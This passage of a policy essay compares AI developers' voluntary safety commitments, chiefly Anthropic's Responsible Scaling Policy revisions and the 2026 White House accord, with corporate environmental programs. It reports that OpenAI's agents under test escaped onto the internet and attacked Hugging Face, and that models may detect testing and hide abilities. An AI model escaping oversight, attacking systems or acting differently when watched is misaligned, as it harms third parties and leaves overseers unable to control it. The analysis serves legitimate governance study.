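We can partly correct for this by considering only the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers. They earned 8 of their 18 possible points for weight security, or 44 percent, while the other ten companies earned none. Poor fit probably accounts for part of the low average. But 44 percent is far below the six companies' average of 74 percent across all 30 indicators, and their weights are presumably the ones most worth stealing. Cost and secrecy could each explain the remaining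 gap, but we can't distinguish between these explanations using the scores.

The scores also don't show whether the commitments changed what companies did. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, compared with 45 percent for those that signed in September, although both groups had more than 15 months to act. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' existing practices were already closer to the commitments. The same kind of self-selection complicates the studies of 33/50.

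Two results for individual companies are clearer than the averages. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that let the US government's AI Safety Institute test their models directly, and they were the only companies to get credit for sharing non-public information with the government. Apple scored zero on labeling the images its models produce, while six of the eight companies with audio or image models got full marks. Most of those six helped run the industry group that sets the labeling standard, so keeping the promise may have taken them little extra effort.

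### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic has revised its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, eight times and published every version, which makes it the easiest framework to track over time. Anthropic originally promised not to build or release a model that could cause a catastrophe until its safeguards kept the risks acceptably low (Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2025).

The policy required Anthropic to have a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), in place if a model reached a certain level of ability. ASL-3, for example, was mainly for models that could help people with modest resources and expertise make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic defined ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined.

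Anthropic's promise to pause always had an exception for what rivals might do. Williams and Freund explain that the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency," such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic broadened the exception so that it could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the same thresholds without equivalent protection. Many readers still took the promise as binding, and Williams and Freund say Anthropic failed to correct them.

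Anthropic (2026) also keeps a public log of changes to the policy, which records some small misses. In 2024 it finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and some tests lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It then extended the deadline to six months, arguing that the shorter one led to rushed work. That may well be true, but the company still responded to its first admitted miss by setting an easier target.

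In May 2025 Anthropic first used its ASL-3 safeguards, which included programs called classifiers that screen users' requests and the model's answers, and stronger protection for model weights. That month it also narrowed the range of threats the security standard covered, which it called a minor revision. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders," meaning employees working for a capable foreign government. The new version excluded all state-compromised insiders, as well as sophisticated insiders acting for anyone else.

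Anthropic (2026) later wrote in its announcement of version 3.0 that it had met ASL-3 "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company," but it gave no figure. The company kept this promise, but it had made the promise somewhat easier to keep just as it came due.

### Version 3.0

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy. It separated what it would do regardless of other companies from what it thought the whole industry should do, and it moved the most demanding safeguards into the second group.

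| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Stop training or release, with an exception for rivals | Delay required only in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Chemical and biological weapons | ASL-3 | At least ASL-3, whatever rivals do |
| Protection of weights against state hackers | Required at higher levels of ability | Recommended for the whole industry |
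| Models that automate AI research | Written case that risks are acceptable, starting at the level of an entry-level researcher | Research goals and public reports, starting at a much higher level |

Anthropic also took on new duties in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The policy requires a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all the company's public models and its riskier internal ones. It also requires a public list of safety goals, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, though Anthropic calls these goals nonbinding. Publishing either document takes staff time and may embarrass the company, but neither requires it to stop training a model.

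Anthropic changed its threshold for automated research shortly before it might have had to act on the old one. On February 10 the company decided that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, hadn't reached the threshold, but said it was getting harder to confidently rule out that it had. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold and the written case it required. Anthropic did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had promised when it released the previous model, so it had already done some of the work for such a case.

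### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic gives four reasons for the rewrite. It doesn't say that pausing had become too expensive, but cost is part of at least two of the reasons.

One of Anthropic's arguments is that the most demanding safeguards may be impossible for a single company. It cites a report by the research organization RAND, which says that protecting model weights against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible." But that statement refers to RAND's fifth and highest security level, and the standard that Anthropic moved from its own commitments to its recommendations was roughly the fourth. The quotation therefore doesn't show that Anthropic couldn't have met the standard it dropped.

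Anthropic also found that it couldn't clearly determine from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't prove that the risk is high. It supported a longer trial in a real laboratory, but the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models are also available by the time such studies finish.

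Anthropic says it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution in these unclear cases, but that is harder to do when the safeguards are expensive. Williams and Freund report that the company also argued that its old policy gave it a reason not to declare a threshold crossed, because doing so would trigger very costly measures or even a pause. Outsiders can't easily detect such reluctance when the test is ambiguous, so q, the chance that they notice a breach, would have been low even if they had read every document.

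The third reason is political. Anthropic had hoped that governments would step in as models became more dangerous, but federal policy had shifted toward competitiveness and growth. In the earlier rule, this shift lowers d·L, the expected cost of regulation that a breach might bring. Acharya and colleagues explain the exits from climate alliances in a similar way.

In the policy, Anthropic gives the most weight to what rivals would do. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. This is an argument about delay cost, although Anthropic counts a loss to society as well as to itself. The worry is reasonable, but a company that only wanted to protect its sales would make the same argument. Anthropic also concedes that "this situation has not yet arisen,"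 so it weakened the promise because of a cost it expected, as a manufacturer might drop a promise to install a scrubber before buying one.

### Promises that depend on competitors

Version 3.0 requires Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model that could dramatically speed up research. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. It must also delay if every competitor with such a model can make that argument and Anthropic can't yet match them.

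These clauses apply where a delay would hurt Anthropic least. A company with a long lead can wait without losing its place, and a company whose competitors all have strong safeguards loses less by paying for its own. But if Anthropic had two close rivals, one careful and one careless, neither clause would require a delay, because Anthropic would have no clear lead and not every competitor would have strong safeguards. One careless rival is enough to release Anthropic from the second clause, much as the most reluctant firm sets the terms in Manzini and Mariotti's model of industry agreements.

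In another clause, Anthropic promises a significant effort to catch up, but not necessarily a delay, if a competitor adopts a better safeguard at a cost Anthropic could match. It also warns that it will often lack the information to know which situation applies.

Later revisions changed the wording more than the obligations. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from July, says that the company "would strongly consider pausing" even where no clause requires it. This commitment is very hard to break because it only requires the company to consider pausing. One change did strengthen outside oversight by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to oversee the company, the power to demand an external review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewer.

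### Arguments over the rewrite

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to see it more favorably. They argue that Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise and use the exception, which would tempt it to play down how much risk it was adding. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and publish more about its risks. They prefer the last option because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company won't follow. They also note that Anthropic kept all the safeguards already in place.

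They still think the change makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking the old promise would have drawn public scrutiny and perhaps a response from regulators. A Risk Report in which Anthropic acknowledges high risk and defends the release anyway won't have the same effect. They worry less about this than others do, partly because they never thought a pause was likely.

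Williams and Freund also object that Anthropic could have set a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or required its board to approve the release of very capable models. Neither promise would have been much of a burden, so the fact that the company made neither is some evidence against the idea that it dropped only the commitments that were too hard to keep. Williams and Freund fear that other developers will copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports.

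Critics outside GovAI were harsher. In November 2026, days before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition organized by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a statement that Anthropic was not a safe AI company (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the organizers cited the February decision to drop unilateral commitments to pause. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they probably didn't all object to the same thing. The statement shows that weakening a promise can damage a company's reputation (r in the earlier rule), but not how much of the damage came from the policy change, because the coalition also accused Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself.

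### A threshold reached and a delay

Anthropic soon reported that it had met the new policy's threshold for automated AI research, in a November 10 stock-market filing quoted in Zinner (2026), *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article with an AI system as co-author. By then the threshold covered two cases: models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or a doubling in the pace of AI progress that automation probably helped to cause. Anthropic based its conclusion on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. It didn't consider its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold by itself.

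Under the earlier versions, a similar finding would probably have required Anthropic to have much stricter safeguards ready, pause, or use its exception for rivals. The current version requires it to pursue ambitious security research, monitor its own development work closely, test its models' behavior and report the results. The February rewrite therefore removed a potentially expensive obligation less than nine months before it might have applied.

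Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic announced on November 30 that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve its alignment, meaning how well it follows human intentions and values. Amodei, the company's chief executive, said no security incident had prompted the delay. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, also describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

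Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If the nearest rival is three months behind, the delay uses up nearly half of the lead. Anthropic also said it was moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work. So a company that had dropped its promise to pause still accepted a delay, just as some firms in the environmental studies cut pollution without joining a program.

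Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement. They might have fallen if investors had expected the six-week delay to be very costly, but the rise is weak evidence of the delay's cost because investors also had other news to consider. Rumors had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption, and Amodei's essay proposed legal limits that would slow Anthropic's rivals too.

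The delay came less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, amid protests and public criticism, so outside pressure may have contributed. Anthropic also said it would try waiting 14 days before using each new leading model to help develop the next. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. Neither the delay nor the waiting period was part of the formal policy yet, since Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as current on December 2.

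### What outsiders can check

Anthropic has published most of what version 3.0 of its policy requires. It released a Risk Report with the new policy and another, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), in August. It has also met some of its safety goals early. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that by October the company had built an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons safeguards, almost three months before the target date. Anthropic set this goal itself and judged whether it had met it, by comparing the system with the results of its own reward programs for outsiders.

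METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to an unredacted version of the August report. In the public version, the company said that AI progress had accelerated "by less than a factor of 2," the level at which the threshold for automated research could apply. According to Zinner, METR calculated that the private figures implied a factor of 1.97. Readers of the public version couldn't have known how close the company was to that level.

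A factor of 2 alone wouldn't have shown that Anthropic had crossed the threshold, because automation must also plausibly explain much of the increase. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed it by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking it hadn't. Even experts with access to the private figures could disagree about whether the policy's condition had been met. Anthropic also withheld forecasts for its future models, and it later relied on those forecasts when it decided that it had reached the threshold. It said it made the redactions to avoid helping other developers go faster.

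In the same report, Anthropic argues that the expected harm from the misalignment it knows about is low, and that severe, pervasive misalignment it has missed is very unlikely. But it acknowledges that it may underestimate its models' covert abilities and how often they recognize that they are being tested. If so, reading the test results more closely wouldn't reveal the problem.

METR's reviews go well beyond anything available for most corporate climate targets. They can show that Anthropic published a report and roughly how candid it was, but are less able to show whether Anthropic's safeguards work, which is what the original promise was about.

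### Commitments and outcomes

The costs in this table are judgments based on what each promise involves, because none of the companies published figures. For the White House commitments, the outcome listed is the evidence Wang and colleagues could find at the end of 2024.

| Commitment | Main type of cost | Outcome | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 companies: report what models can do | Very little, and it helps sales | All 16 did | Strong |
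| 16 companies: reward outsiders who report flaws | Small payments and staff time | Average score of 34%; eight companies at zero | Moderate, since companies had little reason to hide it |
| 16 companies: secure model weights | Security spending and slower research | Average score of 17%; 11 companies at zero | Weak, because of secrecy and poor fit |
| OpenAI: share information with government | Staff time and some confidentiality | Signed a testing agreement | Moderate; the agreement doesn't show how much it shared |
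| Apple: label AI-generated images | Engineering work | No adequate evidence five months after signing | Moderate |
| Anthropic: run tests every three months | Staff time | Missed by three days, then extended to six months | Strong, since the company admitted it |
| Anthropic: ASL-3 safeguards | Security and staff; "reasonable," according to the company | In use from May 2025, after or alongside a narrower security standard | Moderate, mostly self-reported |
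| Anthropic: no training or release without adequate safeguards | Delay | Weakened in February 2026 | Strong on the change, weak on whether cost caused it |
| Anthropic: written case on automated research | Staff time and possible delay | Dropped in February 2026, before the company declared the threshold met | Strong on the change, weak on the cause |
| Anthropic: publish Risk Reports | Staff time and embarrassment | Published in February and August 2026 | Strong on publication, weaker on completeness |
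| Anthropic: better internal search for flaws in safeguards | Research staff | Finished almost three months early | Weak, since the company judged itself |
| Anthropic: delay training by at least six weeks | Delay | Announced in November 2026 and still under way in early December | Moderate on the decision, too early for the result |

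## How far the environmental findings apply to AI developers

A chemical company and an AI developer can both make a promise that is expensive to keep and hard for outsiders to check. But they face different kinds of cost, and outsiders can measure pollution much better than the risk from an AI model. The environmental record is therefore a good guide to only some AI commitments.

### Losing ground to rivals

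Pollution control mostly requires direct spending, and a scrubber costs a company about the same whether or not its competitors buy one. The same is true of some AI safeguards, such as hiring security staff or screening users' requests, so the environmental findings about cost should apply to them fairly well. A pause in training or release is different because how much a company loses by pausing depends on what its rivals do in the meantime.

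Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, explain that the first company to release a product can win customers who then find it expensive to switch, and can secure scarce hardware, data and researchers before its rivals do. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, adds that a company that releases a model later may lose the investors it needs to pay for the next one.

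The earlier rule for when a firm keeps its word needs another term for this delay cost:

c + D ≤ s + q·r + d·L

Here D is what the developer loses to rivals during one pause, so the other terms also cover a single decision instead of a year. Suppose a developer has promised to pause if its safeguards aren't ready. A three-month pause would cost it $1.5 billion ($500 million a month), and regulation would cost it $5 billion. If nothing else matters, the developer keeps its promise only if breaking it would raise the chance of regulation by at least 30 percentage points (0.30 × 5 = 1.5). The table varies these invented figures.

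| Case | Cost of the pause | Increase in the chance of regulation needed |
|---|---|---|
| Three months, rivals carry on | $1.5 billion | 30 points |
| The same, but a breach would also cost an expected $600 million in lost customers and staff | $1.5 billion | 18 points |
| Three months, every rival pauses too, and the loss falls to $100 million a month | $0.3 billion | 6 points |
| Six months, rivals carry on | $3 billion | 60 points |
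| Twelve months, rivals carry on | $6 billion | No increase is enough |

In the last case the pause costs more than the regulation, so the company would break its promise even if doing so made regulation certain. If every rival pauses too, the company mostly postpones its sales instead of losing them, so a much weaker threat of regulation is enough to make it keep its promise.

Developers seem to care about short delays. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR Group, the order President Trump signed in June gives the government up to 30 days of access to certain new models before a developer releases them to other trusted partners. A draft in May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials pushed for 14. At the invented rate of $500 million a month, 90 days would cost $1.5 billion and 14 days about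 $230 million. The real difference is probably smaller, because rivals with similar models would face the same wait.

Delay isn't always so harmful to a company. Askell and colleagues point out that companies that enter a market late can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and they cite work arguing that these advantages often outweigh those of being first. A developer with a long lead also has less reason to trade safety for speed. But the race may have no end, in which case companies that are close together will always have a reason to hurry. If AI systems also speed up the research that produces their successors, a company that pauses for three months could fall behind by more than three months.

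The environmental studies are a worse guide to pauses than to ordinary safeguards. The closest parallel to a pause is BP's promise to produce less oil, because competitors could sell what BP didn't. BP weakened that promise within three years.

The rule also assumes that regulation would hurt the firm. Thomas notes that the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic have both called for regulation, and a law might benefit a developer that would gladly pause if its rivals had to. For such a developer, L is small or negative, so the threat of a law gives it little or no reason to keep a promise. But a company can favor regulation in general and still fight a particular rule, as the bargaining over the 90 days suggests. The finding that firms cut pollution under a regulatory threat therefore applies best to rules that a developer opposes.

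### No public register of risk

American plants must report each year how many pounds of listed chemicals they release, but nobody has a comparable unit for the risk from an AI model.

For AI developers, the closest equivalent to pollution data is a count of incidents. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state alleges in the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

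If every developer published such a count, researchers could compare the counts, much as economists compared accidents at chemical plants. But a company can only count the incidents it notices. According to the state, OpenAI said it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face. Better monitoring also raises the count, so the company that reports the most incidents isn't necessarily the most dangerous. King and Lenox had the same worry about chemical companies that reported their emissions more fully.

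Small incidents may also reveal little about the chance of a catastrophe. Economists struggled to estimate the effect of Responsible Care from 304 serious accidents, and there has been no AI catastrophe to count. Outsiders also can't always see the standards the government uses to review models. In September 2026 a coalition asked the administration to publish its framework for reviewing frontier models (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

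The environmental findings about publicity are a poor guide to AI developers. Citizen groups could name the country's top polluters in an advertisement because every plant reported in the same units, and nobody can yet rank AI developers that way. The studies also don't show how much a given AI commitment lowers risk. They do justify skepticism about any figure offered, since economists with much better data have disagreed about the effect of the 33/50 program for more than twenty years.

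### Six companies instead of a thousand

More than 1,200 firms joined 33/50, and Responsible Care had 130 to 160 American members in the 1990s. Only six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX and Nvidia) signed the White House accord of September 2026, the latest set of voluntary commitments on AI.

Cooperation should be easier among a small number of firms. Six well-known companies can follow one another's releases closely, and a breach by any of them is more likely to provoke a law than a breach by one of a thousand manufacturers. Von Knebel makes a similar argument in a case study of Responsible Care that ends with lessons for AI standards, and therefore advises concentrating on the few most influential developers instead of seeking broad membership.

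But one defector also does more damage among AI developers than in a pollution agreement. Suppose each of six developers has a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and five of them cut that to 0.2 percent. The combined risk falls from about 11 percent to about 3 percent, and two-thirds of what remains comes from the sixth developer. In Dawson and Segerson's model of an industry agreement, one firm can make up for another by cutting twice as much pollution. The five careful developers can't make up for the sixth, because its 2 percent risk would remain even if they eliminated their own.

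Developers also can't watch one another as closely as one might expect in such a small group. A rival can test a public model but can't see what happens in training, and OpenAI apparently missed what its own agents were doing.

Regular contact might help. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reports that the six companies agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards. Discussion almost eliminated missed targets in the Cornell experiment, but the students also faced a large, automatic tax, which the six companies do not. Antitrust law may also make it risky for competitors to agree on a pause.

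The environmental studies probably understate the chance that a few AI developers can cooperate, and overstate what their cooperation would achieve if another developer stayed out.

### Shared reputation

In the 1980s, people who lived far from Dow's plants judged the company by their opinion of the whole chemical industry. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, expects something similar after an "AI Three Mile Island," an accident that would damage every developer's reputation. Each developer would then have a reason to care about its rivals' safety, but also a reason to leave the spending on safety to them.

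Askell and colleagues point out that customers have trouble telling safe AI developers from unsafe ones, because even experts find it hard to explain what a complex model will do. The chemical industry had a similar problem, but its companies sold mainly to other manufacturers, while the leading AI developers sell to the public under their own names. California sued only OpenAI over the July attack, and a rival could well have gained customers from the bad publicity. The chemical industry's history is therefore a better guide to how developers would respond to a disaster than to how they respond to one another's smaller failures.

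### Promises that age quickly

Corporate climate targets often run for five to ten years. In AI, what a safeguard has to do can change within a year, and developers make promises about models that don't exist yet. Thomas argues that a framework written for GPT-3 would have needed substantial revision for GPT-4.

Even the chemical industry found it hard to keep its code, Responsible Care, up to date. An official quoted by von Knebel thought such a program needed a fresh evaluation every five to seven years, and admitted that the trade association had let Responsible Care "go stale" in the late 1990s. Anthropic, by contrast, revised its safety policy eight times in under three years. Frequent revision is reasonable when the technology changes this fast, but it also gives a company more chances to drop commitments that have become expensive.

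The environmental findings probably apply best to a developer's promise to pause if a future model proves dangerous. Like a manufacturer that has pledged to cut emissions but hasn't yet bought a scrubber, the developer has spent almost nothing when it makes the promise, and it learns how much a pause would cost only when the model is ready. By the same logic, a promise to build stronger security now should last longer than a promise to pause later, though nobody has tested this on AI companies.

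### Founders and staff

The decision rule assumes that companies care only about money. Askell and colleagues make the same assumption but call it a worst case. They don't find it plausible, since people who run and work for AI companies care about their effects on the world, and they warn that treating companies as purely profit-driven can be self-fulfilling. Managers' commitment also mattered in some environmental programs, such as Performance Track and WasteWise.

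Staff may have more influence over AI developers than over firms in environmental programs. Von Knebel suggests that a reputation for responsibility helps recruitment most where skilled workers are scarce and can choose their employer on ethical grounds. This describes leading AI researchers well, and they can also see breaches that outsiders would miss.

But good motives don't always favor keeping a promise to pause. A founder who believes their company is the most careful may conclude that pausing would make the world less safe, which is roughly Anthropic's argument. A chemical executive would struggle to argue that releasing more solvent today would make the air cleaner. Trout also lists overconfident, optimistic founders among the reasons a young industry may take too little care. The decision rule is therefore a worse guide to AI developers than to manufacturers, and it could be wrong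 in either direction.

### Which rules are binding

Some of what AI developers once promised is now law. The table separates legal duties from pledges.

| Measure | Legal force | What it covers | Penalty for a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Binding | Published safety documents, incident reports, risk summaries | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Binding once it takes effect in January 2027 | Similar duties | Civil penalties |
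| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary, but a way to meet binding duties | Transparency, copyright, safety and security | None for declining to sign, though the duties in the EU AI Act still apply |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Internal controls, an internal team, an outside auditor, a board committee | None |

SB 53 was the first US law to regulate frontier AI developers, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. As the National Law Review explains, developers must report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Every three months, large developers must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Only the state can sue over noncompliance, but employees can sue if their company retaliates against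 them for reporting a danger.

At the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, a developer would have to commit 1,500 violations before the fines matched the $1.5 billion cost of the pause in the example. The law probably deters breaches more by raising q, the chance that outsiders notice a breach, than by imposing fines.

SB 53 also requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, which gives these voluntary documents some legal force. In an early test of this requirement, a watchdog group alleged in February that OpenAI had broken the law, and its own safety commitments, by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. But while the law can penalize a developer for breaking its published framework, it can't penalize one for openly adopting a weaker framework. That same month, with SB 53 already in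 force, Anthropic dropped its broad promise to pause.

California's suit against OpenAI shows another way that promises can acquire legal force. The complaint cites the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The state alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested its models in secure conditions under constant oversight, but failed to follow its own internal policies. The state seeks penalties and an injunction, and an order to change how OpenAI tests its models could cost the company far more than a fine. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports that the state also accuses the company of obstructing its investigation. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

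If the suit succeeds, other developers will have more reason to do what they say they do, but also to say less about their practices. Fear of being sued also made some Canadian chemical companies reluctant to sign their industry's first statement of good intentions.

### The White House accord

The accord of September 29 resembles the environmental programs most closely. Its controls are voluntary and described as "morally binding" (CBS News, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*, 2026). Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, to have an internal team and an outside assessor each check that the controls work, and to have an independent committee of its board oversee the results.

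*‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that the original one-page text had no penalties or timetable. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch where the other companies agreed to it, but neither company signed.

The companies have since accepted some deadlines. By December 31, each will form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each will have minimum internal standards in place. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying the companies "will aim to" have a board committee meet by then. But Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the commitments remain voluntary and that the auditors have no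 deadline for finishing their work.

Responsible Care gives direct reason to doubt this design, because its audits covered management systems instead of results and had no clear average effect. Under the accord, auditors will assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended," so a company can pass with controls that are intended to do little. Von Knebel adds that chemical companies chose their own auditors, which limited the audits' credibility. The AI companies will also hire their own. The audits would be more informative if all six companies had to meet the same published standard.

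The threat of federal regulation behind the accord also looks weak. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. In that respect the accord resembles Climate Challenge, the apparently ineffective program for electric utilities.

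The accord could make a strict law less likely. Stan reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta proposed the accord and circulated the draft. That is consistent with the modest early pledge in Fleckinger and Glachant's model, but also with Zuckerberg's description of the accord as a start.

In the chemical industry, a voluntary code led to regulation. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the American trade association added a Security Code to Responsible Care. Companies had to sort their plants into four tiers by risk and assess each plant's vulnerability to attack. Von Knebel finds that the later federal program on chemical plant security borrowed both ideas. The AI companies wrote in the accord that it "may make sense" to turn their commitments into law over time, so the accord might also serve as a first draft of regulation.

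### Comparisons with other industries

People who have compared AI with older industries mostly agree that purely voluntary promises are too weak, but they recommend different remedies.

Von Knebel is fairly hopeful about starting with weak standards and strengthening them, since Responsible Care adapted over time. But American chemical companies followed the code for well over a decade before outside audits became compulsory. AI developers may not have that long, and von Knebel acknowledges that weak standards could create a false sense of security. Von Knebel also suggests letting an especially responsible developer lead so that others copy its habits, but they can also copy the leader if it backs away from its commitments.

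Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, draw eight lessons from aviation and nuclear power, where groups of companies have helped improve safety, and make recommendations to AI industry groups and national regulators. These cases balance the chemical studies by showing that industry groups can succeed. But the researchers chose industries where such groups had been important to safety, so the cases can't show how often such groups fail. Both industries also have regulators that can stop a company from operating, and an accident in either industry destroys something the company owns.

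That last condition holds for some AI failures but not others. California alleges that OpenAI's agents broke into the company's own critical systems, and any developer has a selfish reason to prevent that. Developers have less of a selfish reason to prevent a stranger from using their models to make a weapon. The nuclear record should therefore be a better guide to the first kind of failure than to the second.

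Thomas wants Congress to require every large AI developer to join a body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organization that writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 American brokerage firms under the supervision of a federal agency. Membership is compulsory, and FINRA can fine a firm, suspend it or bar it from the business. The AI body would be built from the Frontier Model Forum and funded by its members. It could update technical rules quickly and require a minimum period of testing before release.

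Under this plan, no developer would lose ground to another by delaying, because all of them would have to wait, as in the third case in the table. The plan would also give competitors legal cover to coordinate.

The plan's small membership could help or hurt it. A dozen powerful companies might capture the body that regulates them, though Thomas thinks the public and the supervising agency could watch a dozen members more closely than 3,000. American rules also wouldn't bind every foreign rival. Where outcomes are hard to verify, Thomas favors requirements about a company's procedures. Responsible Care consisted mostly of such requirements, and its results were disappointing. Legal penalties would make companies follow the procedures, but wouldn't guarantee that the procedures lower the risk.

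Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, proposes compulsory insurance against catastrophes, ideally through a specialized insurer that the developers own together. The insurer would have its own money at stake and could demand safeguards. Trout's proposal responds to the limited effect of penalties, which are limited because a company can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose a three-month pause would cost $1.5 billion and lower the chance of a $2 trillion disaster by one in a thousand. The lower risk is worth $2 billion to society but only $500 million to a company worth $500 billion, so the company won't pause.

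Insurance would help only if the policy covered enough of the damage. Thomas points out that the US pool of private nuclear insurers offers policies of $500 million, less than the coverage on a single commercial aircraft. An insurer would also have to estimate the risk, which brings back the problem of measurement.

### Safeguards that nobody required

Developers have adopted some expensive safeguards without being forced, which is the best evidence against a pessimistic reading of the environmental record. Anthropic tightened its security in 2025, and in November 2026 it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. It also withheld Mythos, a powerful model, from general release. According to Fortune (2026), only a small group of trusted partners such as banks and large technology companies had access, although Anthropic added about 150 organizations in June.

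These decisions show that developers sometimes accept large costs, as chemical companies did. The chemical companies' trade association told the Senate that its members had invested more than $17 billion under the Security Code. The figure is the industry's own, and much of the money went toward protecting the companies' own plants, but the spending is hard to dismiss as publicity.

Such examples show that firms sometimes do expensive things voluntarily. They are weaker evidence that firms keep expensive promises when doing so becomes inconvenient. Anthropic's formal policy didn't require it to delay training in November, so it could choose a convenient time and length for the delay. Limiting the release of Mythos cost sales, but the company could still use the model in its own research, so the restriction set it back less against rivals than a pause in training would have. Thomas overstates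 the effect of competition by writing that it left Anthropic "no choice" but to drop its earlier promise. Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, and it later accepted a delay despite the competition.

Skeptics can object that even a modest success rate in the environmental studies offers too much reassurance about AI. If 61 percent of companies meet their climate targets, their cuts still help the atmosphere, and a company that misses its target one year can make up the difference later. Thomas argues that the worst harms from AI may be irreversible, so a developer that breaks a promise might be unable to make up for it. For those harms, how many promises developers keep on average matters less than whether any developer breaks the one that would have prevented a disaster.
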